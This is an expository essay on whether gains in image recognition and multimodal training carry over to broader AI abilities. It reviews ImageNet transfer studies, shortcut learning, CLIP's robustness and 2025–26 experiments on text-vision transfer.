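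OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this economic standard without human-like breadth, and Brockman didn't claim that Astra met it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

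Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester had published a definition a year earlier. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Forrester judged that Astra only just qualified. It also complained that Marcus had switched from the definition he helped to write to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence. Marcus could reply that Forrester's lowest stage is too easy to count as AGI, because it requires competence only within a specific domain and under close supervision.

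### An image labeller and a late-2026 model compared

| Measure | 2012 ImageNet winner | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Points for ten domains | 0% | No published score |
| Profile of ten faculties | Near the bottom on almost all | No published profile |
| Learning efficiency | Local generalisation | Probably broad generalisation |
| Speed of adaptation | Each new task needs an engineer and more training | Learns some new tasks within a session |

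The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would very probably beat GPT-5's 57%, but a system that stores no long-term memories can't score more than 90%, and Forrester reports that what Astra learned while playing unfamiliar games disappeared when the run ended.

Those games were the latest ARC test, on which the leading models had scored about 1% six months earlier. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which gave it a better memory. It also wrote new program libraries during play to deal with unfamiliar games. This goes well beyond labelling new photographs of familiar animals. On Chollet's view, though, the engineers who built OpenAI's software deserve credit for some of the difference between the two scores. Goldfeder and colleagues would want evidence that Astra can learn to outperform people at physical work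 too, which success in computer games doesn't provide.

What would have counted as progress in 2012 also depends on the definition. On the psychometric scale, better labelling could eventually have added at most 2 points. On Chollet's measure, a higher ImageNet score from adding more photographs would not necessarily have been progress, but a network that reached the same score from ten pictures of each category, with no more built-in knowledge, would have been a large step forward.

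## Whether better image recognition carries over to other vision tasks

A network that labels photographs well might also help to spot diseased crops or count animals in drone images. Transfer between vision tasks should be the easiest kind because the tasks are so similar. If progress on ImageNet did not help with other vision tasks, there would be little reason to expect it to help with less similar tasks, such as planning a journey.

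### Other collections of web photographs

Vision researchers long assumed that networks that did better on ImageNet would also do better on other vision tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) first tested this systematically in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They took 16 convolutional networks that scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet with one guess per image, and tested each on 12 other image datasets. These covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each.

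The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's frozen features, fine-tuned the whole network, and separately trained the same design from random weights on the new collection alone. They compared ImageNet accuracy with average accuracy on the 12 collections. Before averaging, they converted each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it.

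The correlation was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning, where 1 would mean that all the points lay on a straight line. For networks trained from scratch it was only 0.55, though it rose to 0.86 on the larger collections. Those networks had not been trained on ImageNet, so part of what carried over was the engineers' design rather than anything a network had learned.

On two collections, ImageNet pretraining barely improved accuracy. At telling apart 196 cars by make, model and year, the best network reached 92.7% when trained from scratch and 93.3% with pretraining. On 100 types of aircraft, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car collection does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into only ten types. Features that separate a sports car from a minivan may not separate two versions of the same hatchback. Pretraining still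 saved time, as fine-tuned networks across the collections got close to their best performance in about one-seventeenth of the training steps needed from scratch.

The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training all 16 networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the versions that developers had published, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used tricks such as label smoothing, which trains a network to give the right answer slightly less than full probability. The tricks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but together they lowered transfer accuracy by as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A developer who used them to gain half a point on ImageNet could therefore make the features worse for other tasks.

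### Camera traps, satellites and microscopes

Kornblith later helped run a similar study with a much less encouraging result. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on each of six image datasets collected for practical purposes. The networks ranged from the 2012 ImageNet winner's design to designs from 2022, and the researchers carefully tuned the training settings for each one. The table gives the trend among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, with all measures converted to a 100-point scale.

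| Task | Gain for each 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Identify proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detect skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnose diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grade eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.1 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The satellite result means little because most networks already scored above 99%. The other tasks had room for improvement. In the public contest for cassava leaves, for instance, the winner's best single network scored 89.5%, but a combination of three reached 91.3%. For retinal photographs, Fang and colleagues clearly improved results by adding training data and varying the colours and angles of the training images, while newer network designs did not help.

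To explain why the two studies' results differed so much, Fang and colleagues favor the source of the pictures. All 12 original collections came from the web, often from the same photo-sharing sites and search engines as ImageNet. People post pictures they consider worth looking at, whereas a camera trap fires whenever something moves and may catch only part of a coyote leaving the frame. The range of ImageNet scores was similar in both studies, so it doesn't explain the difference. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the number of categories and the amount of training data, and with their own methods they reproduced the earlier strong correlation on one of the 12 original collections.

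A statistical measure of how much image collections differ supports this explanation, since it puts the six practical sets further from ImageNet than the 12 web collections are. But distance can't fully explain the results, because accuracy improved most on the microscope images, which look nothing like ImageNet, and barely improved on ordinary photographs of leaves. The researchers suspect that larger networks help most on tasks where there is still a lot to improve.

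### New photographs of the same things

Both studies let the networks train on the new task. A stricter test is to keep the network and the labels the same and change only the photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, now called ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, photographs from about the same years, and nearly the same instructions for the online workers who checked the images.

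Every network did worse, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the design of the 2012 winner fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Measured with five guesses, the best network's loss was equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the networks hardly changed, and a simple formula predicts the new score from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scores 70% on the old test photographs should score 57.5% on the new ones, and a network that scores 80% should score 68.6%. A gain of 10 points on the old photographs therefore corresponds to a gain of about 11 points on the new ones.

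Recht and colleagues found a large fall in scores but almost no change in ranking. Anyone who relied on the old scores had therefore overestimated how well the networks recognise things, but the contest's ranking was still a good guide to which networks were better. If the ranking had changed, researchers might have spent years selecting the wrong networks.

The researchers considered three causes of the fall. Luck in drawing the sample could account for only about one point either way. Years of tuning might have fitted the networks to the images in the old test, but then the newest networks should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. The third possible cause was the choice of photographs. The researchers had recorded what share of online workers agreed that each photograph showed the named object. When they picked only the photographs with the highest agreement, the networks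 scored about 2 points better than on the old test. When they matched the old test's agreement rates, the networks scored about 12 points worse than on the old test. Both sets had correct labels, so the choice of photographs alone moved the average by 14 points.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some unclear photographs got high agreement by luck, and the new test was harder than it appeared. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the fall remained unexplained. But the people whom Shankar and colleagues tested did equally well on both sets, so the new photographs were harder only for machines.

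### Chairs on their sides

Photographs from the same website tend to show objects in similar ways. Chairs stand upright, usually in a dining room, and the photographer stands in front of them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) removed these patterns by paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app told each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, all chosen at random. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

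On those 113 categories, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. A 152-layer network got only 29%. Networks that did better on ImageNet again generally did better on ObjectNet, but the gap showed no sign of closing. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and 15 points between the best and worst camera angles. When Barbu and colleagues counted only the most favourable conditions, most of the lost accuracy returned. This is good evidence that the unusual views caused the drop, rather than something incidental such as poor phone cameras.

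Seven people scored about 95% on ObjectNet in a preliminary test, but they had to name the objects in a scene, which is easier than guessing which one the photographer had in mind. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that the networks had to make that guess, since many of the pictures contain several objects. When he showed them only the part of the picture with the right object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. A later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), estimates that even the largest such gain would leave a gap of at least 15 points. Cropping to the object also removes most of the strange background, so part of the gain may confirm Barbu's point instead of weakening it.

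### Shortcuts

A network can label photographs correctly by using a shortcut, a rule that scores well on a benchmark but fails when an accidental cue in the data is removed. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. Of the cow photographs, 95% show grass and 5% show sand. Of the camel photographs, 95% show sand and 5% show grass. A program that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass and "camel" whenever it detects sand is right 95% of the time. Another program looks at the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

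| Test | Grass detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95% | 90% |
| Each animal on a random background | 50% | 90% |
| Cows and camels swap backgrounds | 5% | 90% |

The benchmark ranks the grass detector first, although it detects nothing about the animals themselves. Training also favors grass, because here it lowers the loss more than shape does. A second test set from the same website would not reveal this reliance on grass, since the cows would still be standing on it. Shortcuts like this may be why networks lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2 and more than 40 on ObjectNet. They may also explain why the networks' rankings stayed similar, since the networks had all learned from the same photographs and had probably picked up similar shortcuts.

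Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture to recognize objects. They made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled in with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched one or the other, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard 50-layer network chose it 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A network of the same design trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture had come from the training data rather than the network's design.

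Texture is enough for a respectable ImageNet score. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) built a network that examines patches of 33 by 33 pixels and adds up the evidence without regard to where each patch was. Cutting a photograph into pieces and shuffling them would change its output little. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time, a higher rate than that of the 2012 ImageNet competition winner. A high score on ImageNet therefore doesn't prove that a network detects an object's overall shape.

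Shortcuts also occur in medicine, where they matter more. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. Many of the images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and many from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, where 1% did. A network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. A network could therefore seem fairly good at detecting pneumonia just by identifying where each X-ray was taken.

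Such studies usually measure the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospital systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. Knowing the hospital system doesn't help when all the X-rays come from Indiana, so the network had learned something about pneumonia. But a buyer who saw only the 0.931 score would have expected the network to do better in Indiana than it did.

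### CLIP and the breadth of training data

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image network that learned from captions and did far better on changed images. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes standard vision networks as "good at one task and one task only", because adapting them to another takes a lot of work. CLIP can sort pictures into any categories a user can name.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them, in batches of 32,768 pairs. If s(i, j) is the similarity between the lists for picture i and caption j, the probability that the caption belongs to the picture is

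p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j) / t) / sum over k of exp(s(i, k) / t)

Here k runs over all the captions in the batch, and t controls how much of the probability goes to the best match. An ordinary photograph labeller uses the same softmax formula, with labels instead of captions. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each picture and of the true picture for each caption. To label photographs, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a teapot" for each category, and the program picks the caption most similar to the picture.

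The best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any ImageNet examples, the same as a 101-layer network trained on 1.28 million of them. CLIP scored much higher than that network on other pictures of the same categories.

| Test | ImageNet-trained network | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
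| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row is unfair to the ImageNet-trained network, because that test includes only photographs that a very similar network got wrong. The other rows are harder to dismiss. In earlier tests, the accuracy of ImageNet networks had always fallen by predictable amounts, but the table shows a network that doesn't follow this pattern.

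Researchers measure the improvement by effective robustness, a network's accuracy on the changed images minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. For an ImageNet score of 76.2%, Recht's formula predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.7 points, compared with about zero for the ImageNet-trained network.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its better results on changed images in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. One was language, which people suspected had given CLIP a better grasp of what things are. The team found the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these photographs with the text, using CLIP's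 method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Neither did better on changed images than its ImageNet score predicted, so language made no difference when the pictures were the same.

They also tried the reverse, training a network with no language model on 15 million varied web pictures and using the captions only for a simple search for category names. It did about as well as a CLIP-style network trained on the same pictures. The method of matching pictures to captions and the wording of the test captions also had little or no effect. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage came almost entirely from the diversity of its pictures. Language helped indirectly, because captions let OpenAI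 use hundreds of millions of pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

Other findings fit this explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removes part of its advantage on changed images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP has no such advantage on photographs degraded by computer-generated effects such as noise and blur, which are presumably rarer on the web than sketches and toys. OpenAI noted that CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, a task that much simpler programs had mastered decades earlier. It attributed this to a lack of similar pictures in CLIP's training data.

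CLIP's results in the table are therefore weaker evidence of generality than they appear. A sketch of a teapot was a new kind of picture for the ImageNet network, but CLIP had trained on many captioned drawings. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP-style networks on web pictures after removing drawings and other renditions, and found that the networks lost a significant part of their usual performance on renditions. In Chollet's terms, CLIP still handled mostly new cases of familiar tasks, but far more tasks were familiar to it. The distinction hardly matters to someone who just needs a program that recognises teapots, but it is important for predicting how the program will cope with a kind of image that its training data did not include.

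### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Training on broader data has continued to improve results. In April 2025 Daniel Bolya and colleagues at Meta released the Perception Encoder, which they trained on billions of captioned images using a refined version of CLIP's method. Without ImageNet training examples, it scored 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The gap of more than 40 points on ObjectNet has disappeared, though the comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it chooses among only 113 categories on ObjectNet but 1,000 on ImageNet.

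Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the tests' labels. Volkov and colleagues looked for photographs on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, agreed with each other but disagreed with the recorded label. This happened more often in the newer test sets than in ImageNet, and they used the difference to estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong, as are at least 436 of the 18,574 in the part of ObjectNet they checked. The estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on the newer photographs than on the old ones. If the newer photographs are harder, some of the supposed label errors will be mistakes that both models made.

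The same team tested how much models depend on an object's surroundings. They cropped tightly around every labelled object in the ImageNet test photographs and showed the models each crop separately.

| Model | Whole photograph | Single objects, cut out |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 58.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 55.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 59.7% |

This time the ranking changed as well as the scores. EVA-02, a vision network fine-tuned on ImageNet, fell from first place to third, just behind Gemma 4, a general-purpose vision-language model from Google. Many of the pieces are small and blurred, and networks trained on whole photographs were trained on few pictures like them. Volkov and colleagues favour this explanation over the more obvious one, that EVA-02 relies on background. When they extended each piece until it met another labelled object,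 EVA-02 recovered to 77.8% and again beat Gemma 4, which scored 65.8%.

ImageNet accuracy has become a poor guide to choosing a model for images other than web photographs. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 recent models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying fungi, plankton and individual beluga whales. He froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features, as Kornblith and colleagues had done. ImageNet accuracy accounted for only 34% of the variation in the models' average scores, compared with 98% for a correlation of 0.99, like the one Kornblith and colleagues found. The rank correlation was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. Correlations usually shrink when the models compared have similar scores, and the lower figure could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.65, so it is weak evidence that ImageNet accuracy stops predicting performance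 on these tasks among the top models.

Training data probably explains the difference from 2018. Kornblith's 16 networks had all learned from the same photographs, so a higher score could only reflect a better design or better training. The models in Stevens's test had learned from very different collections. BioCLIP, trained on pictures of living things, scored 58.5% on ImageNet and 40.6% on fungi, while an ordinary CLIP model scored 83.9% and 27.7%. ImageNet accuracy was still somewhat informative, since SigLIP 2 had the highest ImageNet score of any model family and also the highest average on the ecological tasks.

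Medical images show a similar pattern. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares two pretrained models on five tasks using prostate scans. Pretraining helped more and fine-tuning was faster when the task required smaller changes to the model's existing features. Researchers have to fine-tune a model before they can measure those changes, so the measurement is more useful for explaining why transfer failed than for predicting whether it will.

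The most broadly capable models don't have the best scores on ImageNet. With corrected labels, Volkov and colleagues measured 77.6% for GPT-5.4, which can also write programs and explain jokes, and 91.4% for EVA-02, a far narrower system. GPT-5.4 did better only on photographs whose original labels were wrong. Among those with a single correct label, it scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%, perhaps because EVA-02 had learned some of the benchmark's mistakes.

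## Whether learning to see helps a model to reason, and the reverse

The most capable models of 2026 learned from both text and pictures, so it is hard to tell which kind of data gave them which abilities. Developers also often add vision to a finished language model, which may already have learned to reason. To separate the two influences, researchers train matched models from scratch. They hold the amount of one kind of data fixed, add varying amounts of the other, and test the abilities that the fixed data teaches. For example, if they add pictures to a fixed amount of text and scores on text problems rise, learning to see has helped with language.

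These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether perception helps with other abilities. But every comparison requires training a new model, so most of the models are small. Many use 3 billion weights or fewer to process each token, a small fraction of what GPT-3 used in 2020. The visual data are mostly captioned pictures and video, from which a model can learn more than from ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

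### What text contributes to vision

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion weights on text alone, then connected each one to a ready-made image encoder. A short second stage of training used a million captioned pictures and 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers. This stage was normally the same for every model, so differences in how well the models answered questions about images came from the text.

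In one set of experiments, researchers trained 3-billion-weight models on 30 billion tokens of text each, varying the share of code, mathematics and science. The models' scores on questions about images rose with that share until it reached about 75%. Text describing how things look also helped, but the models needed only a little of it.

The benefit for questions that require reasoning appeared with three image encoders, two of which were trained without captions. Perception depended more on the encoder and on the second stage of training. When Han and colleagues removed the second-stage examples that taught perception, scores fell most on reading text in images and on simple questions about scenes. Scores on reasoning questions fell only modestly, so practice at perception had helped reasoning much less.

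The differences between the better mixtures of text were small. In one series, moving from the mixture that was best for language to one with much more code and mathematics raised average accuracy on image questions from 32.4% to 33.4% and lowered accuracy on text questions from 53.0% to 52.1%. The models were also weak. A typical one correctly answered about 26% of the image questions that required outside knowledge, and guessing gets 25% on a question with four options.

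*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, trained models on pictures and text together. Each model had 2.3 billion weights and received 50 billion tokens of visual data and from zero to 200 billion tokens of text. Models trained on more text did better on every group of image questions, especially those that required background knowledge or reading charts and signs.

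Two less interesting explanations could account for this. The questions are in words, so a model might answer better just because it reads better. The model with the most text also trained on five times as many tokens in total, so it might have improved just because it had more training. The study also found that text improved the models' predictions of images when they had no written prompt, which the first explanation can't account for.

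*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second explanation by keeping the total amount of training data fixed. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. Others trained on 20 billion tokens of these questions and 80 billion tokens of plain text, captioned pictures or video without captions. All of the mixtures produced better answers about images than the questions alone, so broader training helped more than further practice at the task, even when the broader training was plain text.

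### Help that cannot be knowledge

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models on 50 billion tokens of photographs combined with 50 billion tokens of either ordinary web text, invented nonsense words, or "words" that were just one letter repeated a few times. All three helped the models predict images, and the repeated letters helped most. This casts doubt on the idea that text helps vision because it teaches a model about the world.

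They also did the reverse, combining ordinary text with different kinds of pictures. The table shows the change in perplexity compared with training on text alone. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Pictures added | Change in perplexity on text |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

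Similar models in Tong's study had a perplexity of about 15, so all these changes are below 2%. The researchers attribute them to two opposing effects. Training on two kinds of data helps with both, but complicated data compete for the network's limited capacity. If they are right, larger networks should suffer less from the competition. But the explanation doesn't specify why training on both helps. A solid blue square contains no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something other than such facts, perhaps from how the extra task affects training. A lower loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has applied knowledge from one kind of data to the other.

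A further experiment tested whether a concept learned in one task carries over to another. The researchers trained models both to answer questions about computer-drawn scenes and to draw such scenes. They then removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from the drawing examples but left it in the questions. The resulting model was no better at drawing yellow objects than one that had never encountered yellow. Shapes did not carry over either, and neither colours nor shapes carried over from drawing to answering questions when the concept was removed from the questions instead.

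What models learned about sizes, numbers of objects and spatial relations did carry over, at least partly, from answering questions to drawing. Models that had drawn a colour or shape later learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never encountered it. Still, a single network can learn what yellow looks like for one task and be unable to use that knowledge in another.

### What pictures contribute to language

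Adding pictures to the training data has much less effect on how well a model predicts text. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models that received the same amount of text and another 520 billion tokens of visual data. Perplexity on text barely changed. On text similar to the training data, adding video made it slightly better and adding captioned pictures made it slightly worse. On less familiar text, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. The researchers attribute the slightly worse results to the captions rather than the pictures, because captions less like ordinary web text raised perplexity more.

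The design of these models may hide some of the benefit. By default, they have many separate layers for text and images and share only the rest, so roughly half the weights that process a word never process a picture. This reduces competition between the two kinds of data, but it also leaves fewer places where pictures could improve the handling of words. The Meta and Oxford study used the same default.

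Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, used a different design, in which the network learns which of its parts should process each token. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, with up to 75 billion tokens of visual data added. The largest model, which used 3 billion weights per token, averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks without visual data and 46.0% with the most. Some of the text problems were mazes and maps described entirely in words, and the models trained with visual data did clearly better on these. The advantage was negligible in the smallest models and grew with size.

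That result has two weaknesses. On the benchmark that contains the mazes and maps, the text-only model's score fell from 40.3% to 36.0% between its last two tests, so the final gap of about five points could be partly luck. The pictures also came with captions and articles, and a model could have learned about space from that text without learning anything from the pictures.

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, removed the second weakness. The group again trained models of six sizes, but this time in pairs that received the same words in the same order. If a web page about a lighthouse included a photograph, one model received the photograph and the other received blank padding of the same length. Any difference between the two models therefore came from the pictures or from chance.

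On ordinary text, the losses of the two models never differed by more than 0.13%, and their averages on 15 general language benchmarks were about the same. On 15 benchmarks of spatial reasoning posed in words, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with pictures and 39.9% when trained with padding.

Pictures helped mainly with a few kinds of problem. Averaged over training, they added 2.9 points on working out where objects are, 3.0 on following routes and 5.2 on planning. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was within 0.6 points of zero. Physical common sense is one of the main things Yann LeCun expects machines to learn from seeing, but the experiment used still pictures, which show little of how things move, so it doesn't test his proposal to learn from video.

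The planning problems included rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model had to list every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of the problems, and the one trained with padding solved 21.0%. On the harder tower-building problems, with 5 to 12 blocks, they solved 64 and 50 out of 385, a gap small enough to be chance. The model trained with padding more often stopped before the goal, with 1,121 legal but unsuccessful plans against 523. Impossible moves, such as picking up a block that had another on top of it, were more common from the model trained with pictures (882 against 427). Pictures seem to have helped with the overall arrangement more than with the rules for each move.

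Making the model larger helped much more than adding pictures. Among models trained with padding instead of pictures, the spatial average rose from 15.1% for the smallest to 39.9% for the largest, a gain of about 25 points. Pictures added 3.6 points for a model with 128 million weights, about 1.2 for two considerably larger ones, and 4.4 for the largest, so the benefit did not grow steadily with size. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random starting weights, so part of this variation may be chance. These figures are a poor basis for predicting the benefit in a model hundreds of times larger.

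### Removing a vision-related direction

Larger models are too expensive to train in many versions, but researchers can alter the ones that exist. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, did this with ten models from six families, the largest with about 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal representations of text, averaged its representations of images, and subtracted one from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction v that separates text from images. While the model worked on a problem in words, they removed that direction from its representation h:

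new h = h − (h · v)v

For instance, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the new h is (0, 4). The model loses whatever it stored along v and keeps the rest.

In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model trained on text and images together, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following directions given in words and raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, so these changes were not simply the result of general damage to the model. Eight other models showed related patterns with the same basic method, and the tenth did so after the researchers calculated the direction differently.

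It is less clear whether visual training created this dependence. Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design, and accuracy on the directions task fell by only 2 points. They conclude that visual training had introduced the structure. But Meta trained the two models separately, and separately trained networks generally store the same information along different directions. LLaMA-7B could have its own spatial direction, which this test would miss.

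The Qwen models provide a better comparison, because Alibaba builds its vision-language models from its language models. Removing the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered its score on spatial problems by 18.5 points more than its score on logic problems. The text-only model evidently already had a similar direction, which visual training strengthened.

Some models only partly fit the pattern. In BAGEL, which both interprets and generates images, the same kind of change lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems by 53.6 points, so the damage went far beyond spatial reasoning. One Qwen model's accuracy hardly changed on the directions task but fell on other tasks. The method also shows only what a trained model relies on. A model could use vision-related structure for spatial problems and still do no better than a model that solves them another way, so the padding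 experiment is stronger evidence that pictures help.

### Why the help runs mostly one way

Adding text improved every group of visual tests, while adding pictures barely changed general language ability and helped with only a few kinds of spatial problem. This asymmetry comes partly from the tests, since almost any question about an image requires a model to understand words, and many require outside knowledge, but few text questions depend on having seen anything.

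Text also contains a lot of information about the visible world. People describe rooms, routes and the positions of objects, and programs specify shapes by their coordinates. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models wrote programs that drew whole scenes, and a vision network trained on the drawings worked on photographs. A model trained on this much text may have little left to learn from pictures, at least for problems that can be put into words.

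These results give limited support to the idea that perception leads to more general abilities. Learning from pictures helped small models plan and follow routes, even when the problems were in words. It did not noticeably help with mathematics, general knowledge or language as a whole. Unless the effect grows much larger with scale, which nobody has shown, the broad abilities of current models probably come far more from text than from learning to see.

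### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data represent the world in more similar ways as they grow. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like two shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover much of the same structure.

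Researchers test the idea with a collection of captioned photographs. An image network computes a representation of each photograph, and a language model computes one of each caption. The two networks' representations needn't match in length or meaning, because the test compares only which items are close together. For a photograph of a lighthouse, researchers find the 20 photographs closest to it and the 20 captions closest to its caption. If 5 of those photographs have captions among those 20, the overlap is 5/20, or 25%. The alignment score is the average overlap over all the photographs.

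Huh and colleagues found that better language models represent data more like vision models do, as their hypothesis predicts. But the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences between the networks.

Work from 2026 gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cites the benefit of text for image prediction as evidence for it, and the spatial direction in Qwen's text-only model also fits it. Tong and colleagues found that one of their models used nearly the same internal components to describe pictures as to generate them, with correlations of at least 0.90. But the model that could recognise yellow and not draw it shows that knowledge may fail to carry over even within one network. The benefit of repeated letters is also a problem for the hypothesis,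 because meaningless text does not represent anything.

The hypothesis could explain why a language model learns so much about the visible world from text. It is harder to reconcile with the one-sided results, because it treats pictures and text alike. If both revealed the same underlying structure equally well, large amounts of visual data should have helped with language more than they have. One could reply that pictures reveal the structure less efficiently, and that the experiments have been too small to show the benefit.

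### Reasoning in video

All the tests of transfer to language used problems in words. A video generator can attempt a problem in pictures, by showing the solution as it unfolds. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with Google's Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing the walls. Veo 3, which Google had not trained to solve mazes, then produced an eight-second video.

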